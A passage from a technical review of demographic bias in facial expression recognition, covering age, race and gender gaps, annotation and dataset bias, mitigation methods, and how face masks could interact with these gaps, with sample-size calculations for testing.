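| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

For smiling faces, the difference from White people was statistically significant for every group in the table except Latino people. For neutral faces, it was significant for every group in the table and for Middle Eastern people (51.4%). The largest gap for smiling faces was 14 points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 21 points.

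Khan and Stinson conclude that the models were more likely to give non-White people a negative label even when they were smiling. Their figures don't quite show this, because they give the share of negative labels that went to smiling people, not the share of smiling people who got a negative label. The first share can differ between groups even when the second doesn't, if some groups in FairFace smile more than others. Suppose a model wrongly gives a negative label to 10% of smiling people and correctly gives one to 80% of people who look angry or sad, whatever their race. If one group has 500 smiling and 200 angry or sad people, 24% of its negative labels will be wrong. If another has 600 and 130, 37% will be wrong. This 13-point gap is about as large as the largest in the table, even though the model treats both groups the same way. Counting all the smiling faces in each group would show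 how much of the gap this explains.

The same audit found that many supposedly natural photographs are posed. Khan and Stinson drew about 380 images from each training collection, with equal numbers for each expression. They counted an image as posed if, for example, the smile didn't raise the cheeks, the person was a recognisable actor in a scene, or the background was plain. By these rules, 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample were posed. The rules are rough, since a person can smile naturally in front of a plain wall. But if some groups' pictures are posed more often than others', this could produce a gap in recall that a test on spontaneous expressions would not show.

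Khan and Stinson also wanted to check whether annotators had labelled dark-skinned people more negatively, which could have taught the models to do the same, but only 4% of the sampled images showed people with the darkest skin tones, which was too few to tell.

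## Finding the cause of a group gap and reducing it

A system can read one group's faces less accurately than another's for four reasons. The faces may be harder to read, for example because people in the group vary more in how they show anger. Annotators may have labelled the same movement differently depending on who made it. The training images may include few people from the group, or show them mostly with certain expressions. Finally, the model may make poor use of the information in its images and labels. Each cause needs a different remedy. More photographs of older people won't help much if annotators label them wrongly, and no change to the model can recover an expression that the face doesn't show.

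Wang tried to separate these causes for age, using the 2,052 posed photographs in FACES. They show 171 adults: 58 young (aged 19 to 31), 56 middle-aged (39 to 55) and 57 older (69 to 80). The five released models are two versions each of QCS and POSTER++, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet, and NLA, a small CNN whose training gave less weight to doubtful labels.

| Model | Trained on | Young | Middle-aged | Older | Age gap |
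|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS | AffectNet | 92.0% | 84.8% | 78.2% | 13.7 points |
| POSTER++ | AffectNet | 89.2% | 82.4% | 77.5% | 11.7 points |
| QCS | RAF-DB | 77.7% | 68.6% | 62.6% | 15.2 points |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 74.3% | 67.3% | 60.7% | 13.6 points |
| NLA | RAF-DB | 61.5% | 55.8% | 46.8% | 14.7 points |

Each gap is uncertain by 4 or 5 points either way, so all five are clearly real but too close together to rank.

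### Older faces are harder for people too

When 154 people named the expressions in the FACES photographs, they chose the intended expression for 85% of young faces and 76% of older ones, a gap of 8.6 points. Young, middle-aged and older raters all scored 8 to 9 points lower on older faces, so the gap doesn't exist only because young people are unused to older faces.

People may still have stereotypes about older faces, so Wang also trained a simple classifier on only the positions of 68 facial landmarks, with no information about skin. The positions were measured relative to the same person's neutral photograph. When trained and tested within one age group, the classifier was right for 87.1% of young faces and 78.8% of older ones, a gap of 8.3 points. A version trained on young faces scored 75.9% on older ones, only about 3 points below the version trained on older faces, so the rules learned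 from young people mostly carried over.

The two gaps are about the same size, which is good evidence that some of the difficulty comes from how older people posed. They seemed to vary more from one another when posing anger, fear and happiness, but none of the three differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

### What the models add

The models and the raters failed on different expressions, so subtracting the raters' 8.6 points from the models' 12 to 15 does not show that the faces account for more than half of the gap. The table shows how many points each lost between young and older faces. For this comparison, Wang ignored the models' "surprise" output because the raters could not choose surprise.

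| Expression | People | AffectNet models | RAF-DB models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3 | 60.7 | 9.7 |
| Disgust | 13.1 | 1.3 | 30.5 |
| Fear | 1.9 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Anger | 11.4 | gain of 2.2 | 18.7 |
| Sadness | 12.8 | 10.5 | 1.3 |
| Happy | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 8.6 | 11.7 | 16.3 |

The AffectNet models lost 11.7 points on average, 10 of them on neutral faces. These models recognised more than 90% of young neutral faces but only about 31% of older ones, and they read 62% of older neutral faces as sad or angry. In a care home, such a system would report distress in residents who were resting. The RAF-DB models lost 16.3 points, 14 of them on fear, disgust and anger.

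The AffectNet models misread 56% of the older neutral faces that at least nine in ten raters got right. Differences in how hard people found the photographs explained 29% of these models' age effect on neutral faces, and almost none of the RAF-DB models' age effect on anger, disgust and fear. The largest losses in accuracy therefore come mostly from the models and their training, although older faces are somewhat harder for people too.

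Wang then tested four other explanations.

- **Architecture:** The three RAF-DB models range from 11.7 million to 82.9 million weights, but their age gaps differ by at most 1.5 points.
- **Image quality:** The gap remained after adjusting for lighting, contrast and face size. Wang left out the usual measure of sharpness because it responds to wrinkles, and it was 90% higher for older faces.
- **Cropping:** Looser crops greatly reduced the RAF-DB models' accuracy, but the average gap across all five models stayed between 12 and 14 points.
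- **Weaker expressions:** Wang measured how much each face changed from the same person's neutral photograph and sorted the photographs into six levels of intensity. At every level, the models misread older faces 1.3 to 2.4 times as often as young ones.

Changing the training dataset had little effect on the size of the gap either, but it completely changed which expressions the models misread. Two different architectures failed in the same way when trained on the same dataset, which suggests that the specific errors come from the training images or their labels.

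Wrinkles, a common explanation for the age gap, could still contribute to it, although Wang concludes that the results contradict this. The landmark classifier shows that a gap can arise without skin texture, but it measured movement away from a neutral face, so it never had to recognise neutral faces. The AffectNet models could still be misclassifying the folds of a resting older face as a frown.

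The RAF-DB models' confidence was also less reliable on older faces. Expected calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right, calculated over groups of answers with similar confidence. For QCS it rose from 0.10 on young faces to 0.18 on older ones, and for NLA from 0.20 to 0.33. For both AffectNet models it stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 at every age. These errors are averaged over all expressions, so a low value doesn't rule out misplaced confidence on older neutral faces, which a buyer should check separately.

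### Refitting the last layer

Wang kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer on FACES photographs of 36 people, who were all young, all older, or half of each. Wang then tested the networks on photographs of other people from the same collection and averaged the results over 20 random divisions of the participants.

| Model | New layer from young people, tested on young | New layer from young people, tested on older | New layer from both, tested on older | New layer from older people, tested on older |
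|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS, AffectNet | 98.5% | 87.8% | 93.5% | 93.9% |
| POSTER++, AffectNet | 97.6% | 86.6% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| QCS, RAF-DB | 96.6% | 78.2% | 86.5% | 89.1% |
| POSTER++, RAF-DB | 94.7% | 73.7% | 84.7% | 87.4% |
| NLA, RAF-DB | 94.2% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 83.2% |

Training the last layer on young people left accuracy gaps of 11 to 21 points between young and older faces. With a last layer trained on older people, accuracy on older faces ranged from 4.1 points below to 1.2 points above accuracy on young ones. The fixed features therefore contain most of what a classifier needs to read expressions on older faces, and Wang concludes that the problem lies in the last layer.

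The table also shows that age was only part of the reason the released models did poorly on older faces. A new layer trained only on young people raised accuracy on older faces by 9 to 28 points compared with the released models, so those gains must come from adapting to studio photographs and from dropping surprise as a possible answer.

Older faces may still be harder to read than young ones, even though the remaining gap is small. When each age group has a layer trained on its own faces, accuracy is still 4 to 11 points lower for older people. The raters and the landmark classifier showed roughly the same drop, which fits the idea that some of the difficulty is in the faces themselves.

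Because Wang refitted and tested the models on the same collection, the results may not carry over to ordinary camera images. The gap could also be different for spontaneous expressions than for posed ones. All five models were pretrained on MS-Celeb-1M, so the experiment can't rule out that this pretraining contributed to the gap. It also can't separate the effect of having few older faces in RAF-DB and AffectNet from the effect of bad labels in those collections. Separating the two would require refitting the last layer on the collections' own images, with a controlled mix of ages.

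### Why a larger comparison found little age bias

Hosseini and colleagues compared seven models and found age the least biased attribute, but DeepFace classified only 1% of their faces as over 54. The age classifier used in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* classified 7.5% of an AffectNet sample and 6% of ExpW as 60 or over. If that classifier is more accurate, DeepFace placed most older people in the 33-to-53 group.

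The scores of Wang's models differed by only 6 to 9 points between young and middle-aged adults, who made up most of the comparison. Hosseini and colleagues found similar gaps, of 3 to 10 points, in recall for neutral faces. The neutral expression had the largest age gap in five of their seven models.

The test labels also differ, because only FACES records which expression each person was asked to pose. If an annotator labels an older person's resting face in an internet photograph as sad and the model makes the same error, the model's answer counts as correct.

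Some of the fairness measures also make failures on rare expressions look small. Fearful faces make up 3% of the merged collections. If a model's recall for fear fell by 37 points in one group, the share of that group's faces labelled fearful would fall by only about 1 point, so demographic parity would barely reflect the problem.

### When annotators judge the same movement differently

Biased labels can create a gap even if every group is well represented. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* compared the emotion labels given to men and women whose faces showed the same muscle movements, as measured by the software OpenFace. Among AffectNet faces with raised mouth corners but no raised cheeks, annotators called 73% of the women and 61% of the men happy. Among RAF-DB faces with lowered brows, they called 30% of the men and 6% of the women angry.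 The anger comparison matched only one movement at a time, so other differences between the faces may explain part of that gap. Two laboratory collections showed no significant differences, but they are much smaller.

The evidence on age is weaker. Among AffectNet faces with the same kind of smile, the share labelled happy fell from 75% for people under 20 to 53% for those aged 60 or over. But in RAF-DB, annotators were most likely to call people aged 40 to 69 happy when their cheeks and mouth corners were both raised. The paper compares RAF-DB faces under and over 40 and gets the opposite result, but those figures don't agree with the four age groups they should combine. The researchers checked OpenFace's accuracy separately for men and women but not for different age groups, and wrinkles could affect its measurements.

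Still, biased labels could help explain why the AffectNet models classify older neutral faces as sad or angry. The FACES raters were also less accurate on older neutral faces than on young ones, by 11 points. If AffectNet's annotators made similar mistakes, the models would have learned them.

To test whether models inherit this kind of bias, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 to recognise happy faces in ExpW. They then tested it on laboratory portraits in which the same share of men and women were happy. It labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy, a gap of 5.7 percentage points. Next, they changed randomly chosen training labels until men and women with the same facial movements had the same chance of being labelled happy. A model trained on the changed labels had a gap of 0.5 points. This model's training set also had equal numbers of men and women for each combination of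 movements, so the new labels may not account for the whole reduction.

### When training images link groups to expressions

A model can also learn which people tend to appear with which expression. AffectNet is 51% women overall, according to software estimates in *Biased Heritage*, but women make up 60% of its happy faces and only 28% of its angry ones. The paper calls this imbalance stereotypical bias, and distinguishes it from representational bias, where a group is under- or over-represented in the whole dataset.

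One of its measures of stereotypical bias is Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2/n}{\min(G-1,\;E-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $G$ the number of groups and $E$ the number of expressions. The statistic $\chi^2$ measures how much the counts differ from those expected if group and expression were unrelated. $V$ is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the relationship is as strong as possible. For gender and expression in AffectNet, the paper's counts give a $V$ of about 0.19.

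To find out which kind of bias models inherit more strongly, the researchers built 66 deliberately skewed training sets from AffectNet, some by gender and some by race. Some sets changed the share of women or White people across all expressions. Others changed it only among happy faces, or raised it among angry faces and lowered it among sad ones. All the gender sets had the same size and mix of expressions, as did all the race sets. The researchers trained a ResNet50 three times on each set and tested all the models on AffectNet's usual test images.

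Linking a group to particular expressions generally produced larger gaps than making the group scarce across all expressions. The effect was usually strongest when the researchers skewed anger and sadness in opposite directions. When they skewed only happy faces by gender, the gaps stayed small until nearly all of them were of one gender. The natural imbalance among AffectNet's happy faces is far smaller.

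The skewed sets also made the models less accurate overall. In the gender experiments, removing images of women showing particular expressions raised the error rate by up to 5%. Correcting such imbalances may therefore improve both fairness and accuracy.

These results come from a single CNN and from group labels estimated by software, and the researchers did not test age. The weak effect of scarcity may not apply to older people, because aging skin can change how even a resting face looks.

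Similar associations appear in the much larger collections used for general pretraining. *Unmasking LAION-5B* examined 79,902 faces from a collection of billions of captioned internet images, which developers use to train image generators and other models. Software estimated each person's age, gender, race and expression. The paper measured associations with Ducher's Z, which for a positive association is

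$$Z = \frac{p_{ge} - p_g p_e}{\min(p_g, p_e) - p_g p_e}$$

where $p_g$ is the share of faces in the group, $p_e$ the share with the expression and $p_{ge}$ the share with both. Zero means no association and 1 means the strongest possible one. The score was 0.42 for men and anger and 0.19 for women and happiness. If 60% of all the faces are men, a score of 0.42 means that men make up about 77% of the angry ones. Associations with age were weaker, but people under 30 were under-represented among angry and disgusted faces.

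The expression labels came from Emo-AffectNet, a model trained on several expression datasets, which correctly classifies 66% of AffectNet's test images. If it tends to label men or resting older faces as angry, its labels will show these associations even where the pictures don't contain them. People would need to label a sample of the faces to rule this out. The paper also didn't test whether a model pretrained on the collection inherits the associations, so it identifies a possible source of bias but doesn't show that expression models are affected.

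### Balancing the training images

The most direct remedy for skewed training images is to use equal numbers from each group for every expression. In *Biased Heritage*, models trained on balanced sets usually had smaller gaps and fewer errors than models trained on the most skewed ones. But the researchers balanced AffectNet by discarding images, which can remove much of the dataset. Balancing by gender kept 83% of the images, while balancing by race kept only 26%, even after they left out two groups that had too few images. The final training sets for race were about an eighth of the size of those for gender. According to the researchers, this is why models trained on them had an error rate about 8% higher.

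Giving rare images more weight avoids discarding the others, but it can't add variety. If a collection contains only a few older people showing fear, the extra weight will make the model learn more from the peculiarities of those faces. Balancing also leaves biased labels in place. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) notes that balancing the groups doesn't completely remove the bias even in identity recognition, where labels depend much less on opinion.

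### Training with age information

Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, kept all the images and weighted them by age and expression. They used software to estimate ages in AffectNet. For an image with expression $s$ and age group $a$, the weight is

$$w_{s,a} = \frac{N_{\min}}{N_{s,a}}$$

where $N_{s,a}$ is the number of images with that combination and $N_{\min}$ is the number in the rarest combination. If the rarest has 50 images and another has 5,000, each image in the larger group counts for a hundredth as much.

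They tested the method on Swin, a transformer, and on two CNNs, the small MobileNetV3 and the larger ConvNeXt. The table shows macro F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Training | Children | Adults under 60 | People over 60 | Gap between the adult groups | Average of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | Ordinary | 77.8 | 83.1 | 73.3 | 9.8 | 78.0 |
| MobileNetV3 | Age-weighted | 75.7 | 80.4 | 76.2 | 4.2 | 77.4 |
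| Swin | Ordinary | 74.4 | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.3 | 77.5 |
| Swin | Age-weighted | 75.9 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 3.7 | 80.2 |
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 78.1 | 84.5 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 79.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Age-weighted | 77.0 | 85.2 | 81.4 | 3.8 | 81.2 |

For Swin and ConvNeXt, the gap shrank by roughly half or more, and the average score rose by about 2 to 3 points. For MobileNetV3, about half of the narrowing came from lower scores on younger adults, so a smaller gap alone does not prove that a model is better.

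Before the change, all three models often misclassified older people's neutral faces as sad or angry, as Wang's AffectNet models did. Weighting greatly reduced this error in ConvNeXt but slightly lowered its scores for anger, disgust and fear in older people.

Two other methods combined the weights with a more direct use of age. Training the model to estimate age as well as expression reduced ConvNeXt's gap to 4.7 points but increased Swin's to 8.5. Giving the model the person's age as an input produced gaps of 2.5 to 4.8 points, but this requires knowing or estimating each person's age whenever the system is used.

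All the older faces in the test came from FACES, while the younger adults' faces came from five collections, so part of each gap may reflect differences between collections. The comparison before and after weighting is more reliable because it used the same test images.

### Hiding group information from the model

Other methods are designed to remove information about gender, race or age from the features so that the classifier can't use it. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* tested two of them. Uniform confusion changes the features until a second classifier can only guess the person's gender. Gradient projection removes the part of each training update that would help such a classifier.

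The researchers also tested two methods that use gender explicitly during training. One trains the model on combined labels such as "happy woman", and the other gives each gender its own output layer.

They proposed a different kind of loss, based on muscle movements. It takes three training faces: $x_i$ and $x_j$, which show the same movements, and $x_k$, which shows different ones. With $f$ for the model's features and $\alpha$ for a required margin, the loss is

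$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(x_i)-f(x_k)\rVert^2 + \alpha\right)$$

An extra term in the training loss pushes the model to represent faces with the same movements similarly, even if annotators labelled a woman happy and a man neutral. The model still learns from the labels through the usual loss but is less likely to copy their bias.

The table shows the percentage of women each model labelled happy minus the percentage of men it labelled happy, on portraits with equal shares of happy men and women. Each figure is an average of five runs, followed by the variation between them.

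| Training method | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9 ± 3.5 | 7.9 ± 0.9 |
| Uniform confusion | 4.6 ± 0.8 | 8.5 ± 2.1 |
| Gradient projection | 3.6 ± 1.4 | 7.0 ± 3.6 |
| Combined labels | 7.6 ± 2.4 | 6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Separate output layers | 2.9 ± 1.5 | 6.2 ± 3.5 |
| Muscle-based loss | 0.6 ± 2.0 | 2.8 ± 2.9 |

The muscle-based loss produced the smallest average gap in both models. Hiding gender helped less, and uniform confusion slightly increased MobileNetV2's gap. Faulty labels could explain these weaker results, because the model still learns from them. Results varied too much between runs to rank the weaker methods. The paper doesn't report the models' accuracy, so the smaller gaps may have come with lower accuracy.

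*Advancing Fair Facial Expression Recognition* describes another such loss, called kernel mean shrinkage, which reduces the difference between the features of demographic groups. It reports fairer results on RAF-DB and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It also reports that when the training data was unbalanced, algorithms that adapt the size of each update, such as Adam, were more likely to reach fair solutions than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Developers can easily try a different algorithm, since the change requires no new images or group labels.

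Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that expression recognition models should not be made to ignore age. A lender might have good reason to ignore an applicant's age, but a model that reads faces has to account for how ageing changes them. Their results support this, though they did not test a method that hides age. The case for making a model ignore gender is stronger, because the same facial movement received different labels depending on gender.

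### Separate attention for each group

Group-separated transformers account for group differences within self-attention. *Fair Facial Attribute Recognition via Group-Decoupled Vision Transformer with Mask-Guided Correlation Suppression* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first sorts each image into a subgroup, such as women with long hair. The model learns a separate query matrix for each subgroup but uses the same key and value matrices for all of them. It can therefore pick out different features in different groups while still learning from everyone's images.

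A second method addresses unwanted associations with two transformers. The first learns which regions of the picture reveal a person's group but are irrelevant to the task. The second trains with those regions hidden and learns to rely more on the rest of the face.

Huang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks for facial attributes. They did not test expressions, where separating the regions could be harder because the same part of the face may reveal both age and anger. Sorting people into subgroups can also cause errors, because a person placed in the wrong subgroup would get queries trained for a different one.

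### Refitting as a practical remedy

Refitting a network's last layer takes much less data and computation than training a new model. Wang refitted only that layer, using 432 photographs of 36 people. A layer trained on older people was 6 to 14 percentage points more accurate on older faces than one trained on young people.

The gap shrank partly because accuracy on young faces fell. Judging from the figures, NLA was at least 7 points less accurate on young people with a layer trained on older people than with one trained on young people, and the other two RAF-DB models lost at least 3 points. Training on both age groups is probably better for a system with users of all ages. It achieved 76% to 94% of the improvement for older people. However, Wang reports its accuracy only on older faces, so a developer would need to check its accuracy on younger ones.

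The choice of people for the new training photographs therefore matters. Adapting a RAF-DB model with pictures of young colleagues would probably make it more accurate for everyone at the new site. But in Wang's test, this kind of refitting left age gaps of 18 to 21 points, compared with 14 to 15 in the released models.

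## Testing masks and demographic groups together

Suppose a system is 12 points less accurate on older faces than on young ones and loses 30 points when people wear masks. Its accuracy on masked older people could still be better or worse than those two figures suggest, because the mask might cost older people less than young ones, or more. To find out, a tester has to calculate mask loss separately for each group. With $A_u$ for accuracy on uncovered faces and $A_m$ for accuracy on masked ones, the difference in mask loss between groups $a$ and $b$ is:

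$$D = (A_u^a - A_m^a) - (A_u^b - A_m^b)$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% in one group and from 80% to 50% in the other, $D$ is zero. The system is 10 points less accurate on masked faces from the second group, but the gap is the same on unmasked faces. Testing only masked faces can't show whether masks caused a gap or it already existed without them.

A brief search found no published study that tested an expression model on masked faces and compared the results across demographic groups. The 2021 survey *Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis* lists fairness under occlusion as an open challenge for identity recognition as well. The closest evidence comes from face detectors, systems that identify masked people, and experiments in which people judged masked faces.

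### Face detectors and damaged images

An expression system can't label a face that its detector misses, so unequal detection affects it too. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on 66,662 photographs. They made 75 damaged copies of each, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and digital noise, at five strengths. They counted an error when a service found a different number of faces in a copy than in the original. Comparing each copy with its own original isolates the effect of the damage.

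Older people had higher error rates in all four collections, and men had higher rates than women in three, by 0.7 to 1.7 points. In a collection of videos of actors, the error rate was 9.7% for people with darker skin and 8.5% for people with lighter skin. The difference was larger among younger men, with 27 errors on darker-skinned men for every 20 on lighter-skinned men. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added three academic detectors and found the same groups at a disadvantage. The commercial services' disparities were generally as large as the academic models'.

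None of the 15 kinds of damage covered part of the face, so these results don't show that a mask would have the same effect. Harder conditions also don't always widen a gap. Dim light raised the overall error rate from 7.8% to 12.5% but narrowed the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people from roughly 0.6 percentage points to 0.3. The odds of an error for darker-skinned people went from 1.09 times those for lighter-skinned people to 1.03 times.

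### Identifying people in real masks

The best evidence with real masks comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs an annual trial of face recognition at a mock airport kiosk. AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021) reports on the 2020 trial, which covered 60 systems. Without masks, 32 systems reached 95% success for White volunteers and 22 for Black volunteers. When volunteers wore their own masks, the best systems still reached 95% for White volunteers and other groups, but not for Black volunteers.

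A pass mark is a poor way to compare how much accuracy each group lost. A system whose accuracy fell from 99% to 96% for one group and from 96% to 94% for another could miss the mark only for the second group, even though that group lost less. But Yevgeniy Sirotin, technical director of the facility that ran the trial, also told the conference that errors "did not increase equally" and that performance declined more for some racial groups than for others. Some of the extra errors happened because the camera never took a picture, and this too affected Black volunteers disproportionately. An expression system with the same camera and detector would have the same problem.

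The 2021 trial involved 601 people and 50 combinations of camera and matching software. According to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022), the systems identified 95% of people without masks and 86% of people with them. Three-quarters of errors occurred during photo capture. The systems correctly matched 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of those with darker skin, but these figures aren't broken down by mask use, so they don't show whether masks widened the gap.

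NIST had enough data to settle the question for drawn masks. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) ran 152 algorithms on 6.2 million photographs in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*. They postponed reporting results by demographic group until developers had submitted more algorithms that could handle masks, and a search found no later NIST table of these results.

### Identifying people behind drawn coverings

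In *Fairness Under Cover*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2024) compared how much accuracy fell for each group when faces were covered. They tested whether four CNNs could tell if two photographs showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs from each of four ethnic groups. They then drew coverings, including face masks, sunglasses and carnival masks, on one photograph in each pair. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models.

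| Group | Uncovered | One covering | Loss | One or two coverings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 93.4% | 77.1% | 16.3 points | 72.9% | 20.5 points |
| Asian | 93.4% | 79.4% | 14.0 points | 75.8% | 17.6 points |
| Caucasian | 95.3% | 81.7% | 13.6 points | 77.6% | 17.7 points |
| Indian | 94.6% | 80.4% | 14.2 points | 76.1% | 18.5 points |

Accuracy fell most for African faces in every model and at both levels of covering, by 1.4 to 3.9 points more than for Caucasian faces. With 6,000 pairs per group, chance could produce a difference of about 1.5 points, or more if the same people appear in several pairs. The smallest of these differences could be noise, but the consistency across models suggests a real effect.

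Some fairness measures appeared to improve when faces were covered. For one model, the error rate without coverings was 7.5% for African faces and 4.8% for Caucasian ones, a ratio of 1.56. With one covering, the rates rose to 24.1% and 18.7%, and the ratio fell to 1.29 even though the gap doubled from 2.7 to 5.4 points. Mamede and colleagues attribute the apparent improvement to the overall rise in errors. A mask test should report the difference in points and each group's accuracy, so that readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

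To look for a cause, they mapped which pixels had most influenced each wrong decision. When a model failed to recognise that two pictures showed the same person, more of the influential pixels usually lay on the covering for African faces than for other groups. For one model, the share was 48% for African faces, 42% for Caucasian faces and 37% for Asian faces. This may explain only a small part of the extra loss. In the published error rates, the difference between African and Caucasian faces came mostly from the opposite mistake, accepting two strangers as the same person, and the maps showed no significant difference between groups for that mistake. Much of this result may not apply to expression models, because they don't compare strangers.

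Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2024) found far larger differences in *Mask-up*. They tested whether 13 identity systems could match a photograph with a copy of itself that had a mask drawn on it. Without the mask, a system should almost always match the two, so the failure rate is close to the loss from the mask. On a set of US studio portraits with blue cloth masks, the commercial service Face++ had a match rate 57 percentage points lower for Black men than for White men. Amazon's service matched everyone, so such a gap is avoidable. Most of the paper's other disparities compare the best combination of group and mask with the worst. For example, an 87-point gap for the open-source model ArcFace compares Latino men in surgical masks with Black men in N95s, and the type of mask could account for some of it.

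### People reading masked faces

In *Masking our emotions*, people judged the expressions of Black and White actors with and without medical masks. They recognised anger and sadness better on White actors and disgust better on Black ones. Masks tended to widen the racial difference for anger and surprise but narrowed it for fear. If models behave similarly, these differences could cancel out in an average over expressions.

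There is little evidence on whether the sex of a masked person affects how accurately their expression is read, because experiments often use very few faces. Thomas and colleagues, for example, used the faces of only two women and two men.

*Surgical face masks do not impair the decoding of facial expressions* compares viewers of different ages, not faces of different ages, but the difference between groups again depends on the choice of scale. Masks lowered the paper's accuracy score by 0.05 for older viewers and 0.09 for younger ones. Older viewers had started lower, so both groups lost about 29% in relative terms.

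### Why a mask might widen or narrow a gap

The following explanations are hypotheses, because nobody appears to have tested them on expression models. The last column gives an experiment that could help check each one.

| Hypothesis | Expected effect on the disadvantaged group's mask loss | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The training images include few masked faces from the group | Larger | Retrain with equal numbers of masked faces from each group |
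| The model reads the group's eyes and brows less well | Larger | Crop the faces above the mask line, so that no fabric is visible |
| The mask's colour upsets the camera or detector more on some skin tones | Larger | Photograph the same people in white, blue and black masks |
| Masks fit the group's faces badly | Larger | Compare people whose masks cover the same share of the face |
| The hidden lower face had been misleading the model | Smaller | Count how often a mask turns wrong answers into right ones |
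| The model was already doing badly, so it has less accuracy to lose | Smaller | Compare expressions on which both groups start at similar accuracy |

Drawing masks on existing training photographs won't fix a shortage of people from one group, such as the lack of fearful African-American faces in RAF-DB.

The hypotheses about the eyes and the lower face predict opposite effects of masks on accuracy for older people. Wang's AffectNet models often classify older neutral faces as sad or angry. If drooping eyelids cause this, a mask leaves them visible and hides the features that might correct the error. If folds around the mouth are the cause, a mask hides them and could make the model more accurate on those faces.

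Sirotin pointed to the strong contrast between a bright white mask and darker skin. Ngan and colleagues added that a white mask could make a camera underexpose the area around the eyes, while a dark one could make it overexpose that area. In their test, many algorithms made more errors with black and red masks than with white and light-blue ones. But software added those masks after the photos were taken, so they couldn't have affected exposure.

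Mask fit could affect the results a good deal. For the median recent algorithm in the NIST test, the rate of failed matches was about 6 times the unmasked rate with the mask below the nose, 20 times with it in the usual position and 30 times with it close to the eyes. NIST's software fitted each mask to the face, whereas real masks come in a few sizes. Drawn masks may therefore hide a difference between groups that real masks would cause. MaskTheFace also couldn't place a mask on about 28% of the FairFace images that Jaiswal and colleagues tried. If such failures are more common in one group, the test will lose more of that group's difficult pictures.

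### Designing the test

An inexpensive first test would be to draw masks on the FACES photographs and compare how much accuracy drops for young and older adults. The masked and unmasked versions would show exactly the same expressions. A test of race or skin tone needs other photographs, because everyone in FACES is Caucasian.

The tester should then repeat the comparison with real masks. A collection described by DHS S&T (2020), the department's science and technology branch, is a good model. Two devices photographed 582 volunteers unmasked, in a black surgical mask, a blue surgical mask and a white KN95, and in their own mask. The standard masks keep colour and shape the same for every group, and the personal masks show what people actually wear.

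An expression test would add the seven expressions, with two unmasked photographs of each. If the model often labels the two unmasked photographs differently, some of the change seen with a mask must come from the person posing again. The order of masked and unmasked photographs should vary between people, in case they tire.

Test records should include measured skin tone as well as self-reported race. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) did not analyse masks, but they looked for the characteristics that best predicted match scores in 148 combinations of camera and software. The measured lightness of the face was among the best predictors for 61% of the combinations, and race for 6%. They also found that differences between men and women were less than half as common when the comparison photographs came from the same day. This is a reason to take all of a person's pictures in one session.

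The results should give $D$ for each expression as well as overall, with the same mix of expressions in every group. Faces that the detector missed should count as errors in the main result, since they get no correct label. A second calculation that excludes the missed faces would show how much of the difference comes from the classifier.

### How many people it takes

Masking can turn a right answer into a wrong one or, less often, a wrong answer into a right one. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of faces for which each happens. The mask loss is $p-q$, and the variance of the change for a single face is:

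$$\sigma^2 = p + q - (p-q)^2$$

To detect a difference in loss of $\delta$ between two groups, each group needs about this many independent faces:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false finding at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose masking turns 27% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by 25 points, and the variance of the change per face is 0.2275. If both groups have about that variance, detecting a 5-point difference between their accuracy losses takes about 1,430 faces per group, each photographed with and without a mask.

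Testing the same faces with and without masks saves a lot of work. If accuracy fell from 80% to 55% and the masked and uncovered pictures showed different people, the test would need about 2,560 people with masks and another 2,560 without in each demographic group.

The table applies the same assumptions to smaller samples, with one face per person.

| Faces per group | Where such a sample might come from | Smallest difference in loss with an 80% chance of detection |
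|---|---|---|
| 1,430 | A purpose-built test | 5 points |
| 440 | All 880 validation images in Occlu-FER, split evenly between two groups | 9 points |
| 291 | The 582 DHS volunteers, split evenly | 11 points |
| 55 | One of Occlu-FER's eight categories, if all are the same size | 25 points |

The figures for Occlu-FER are too favorable because its masked and uncovered pictures are not matched. Even with perfect matching, tests on a dataset of that size would fail to detect most differences of 5 points.

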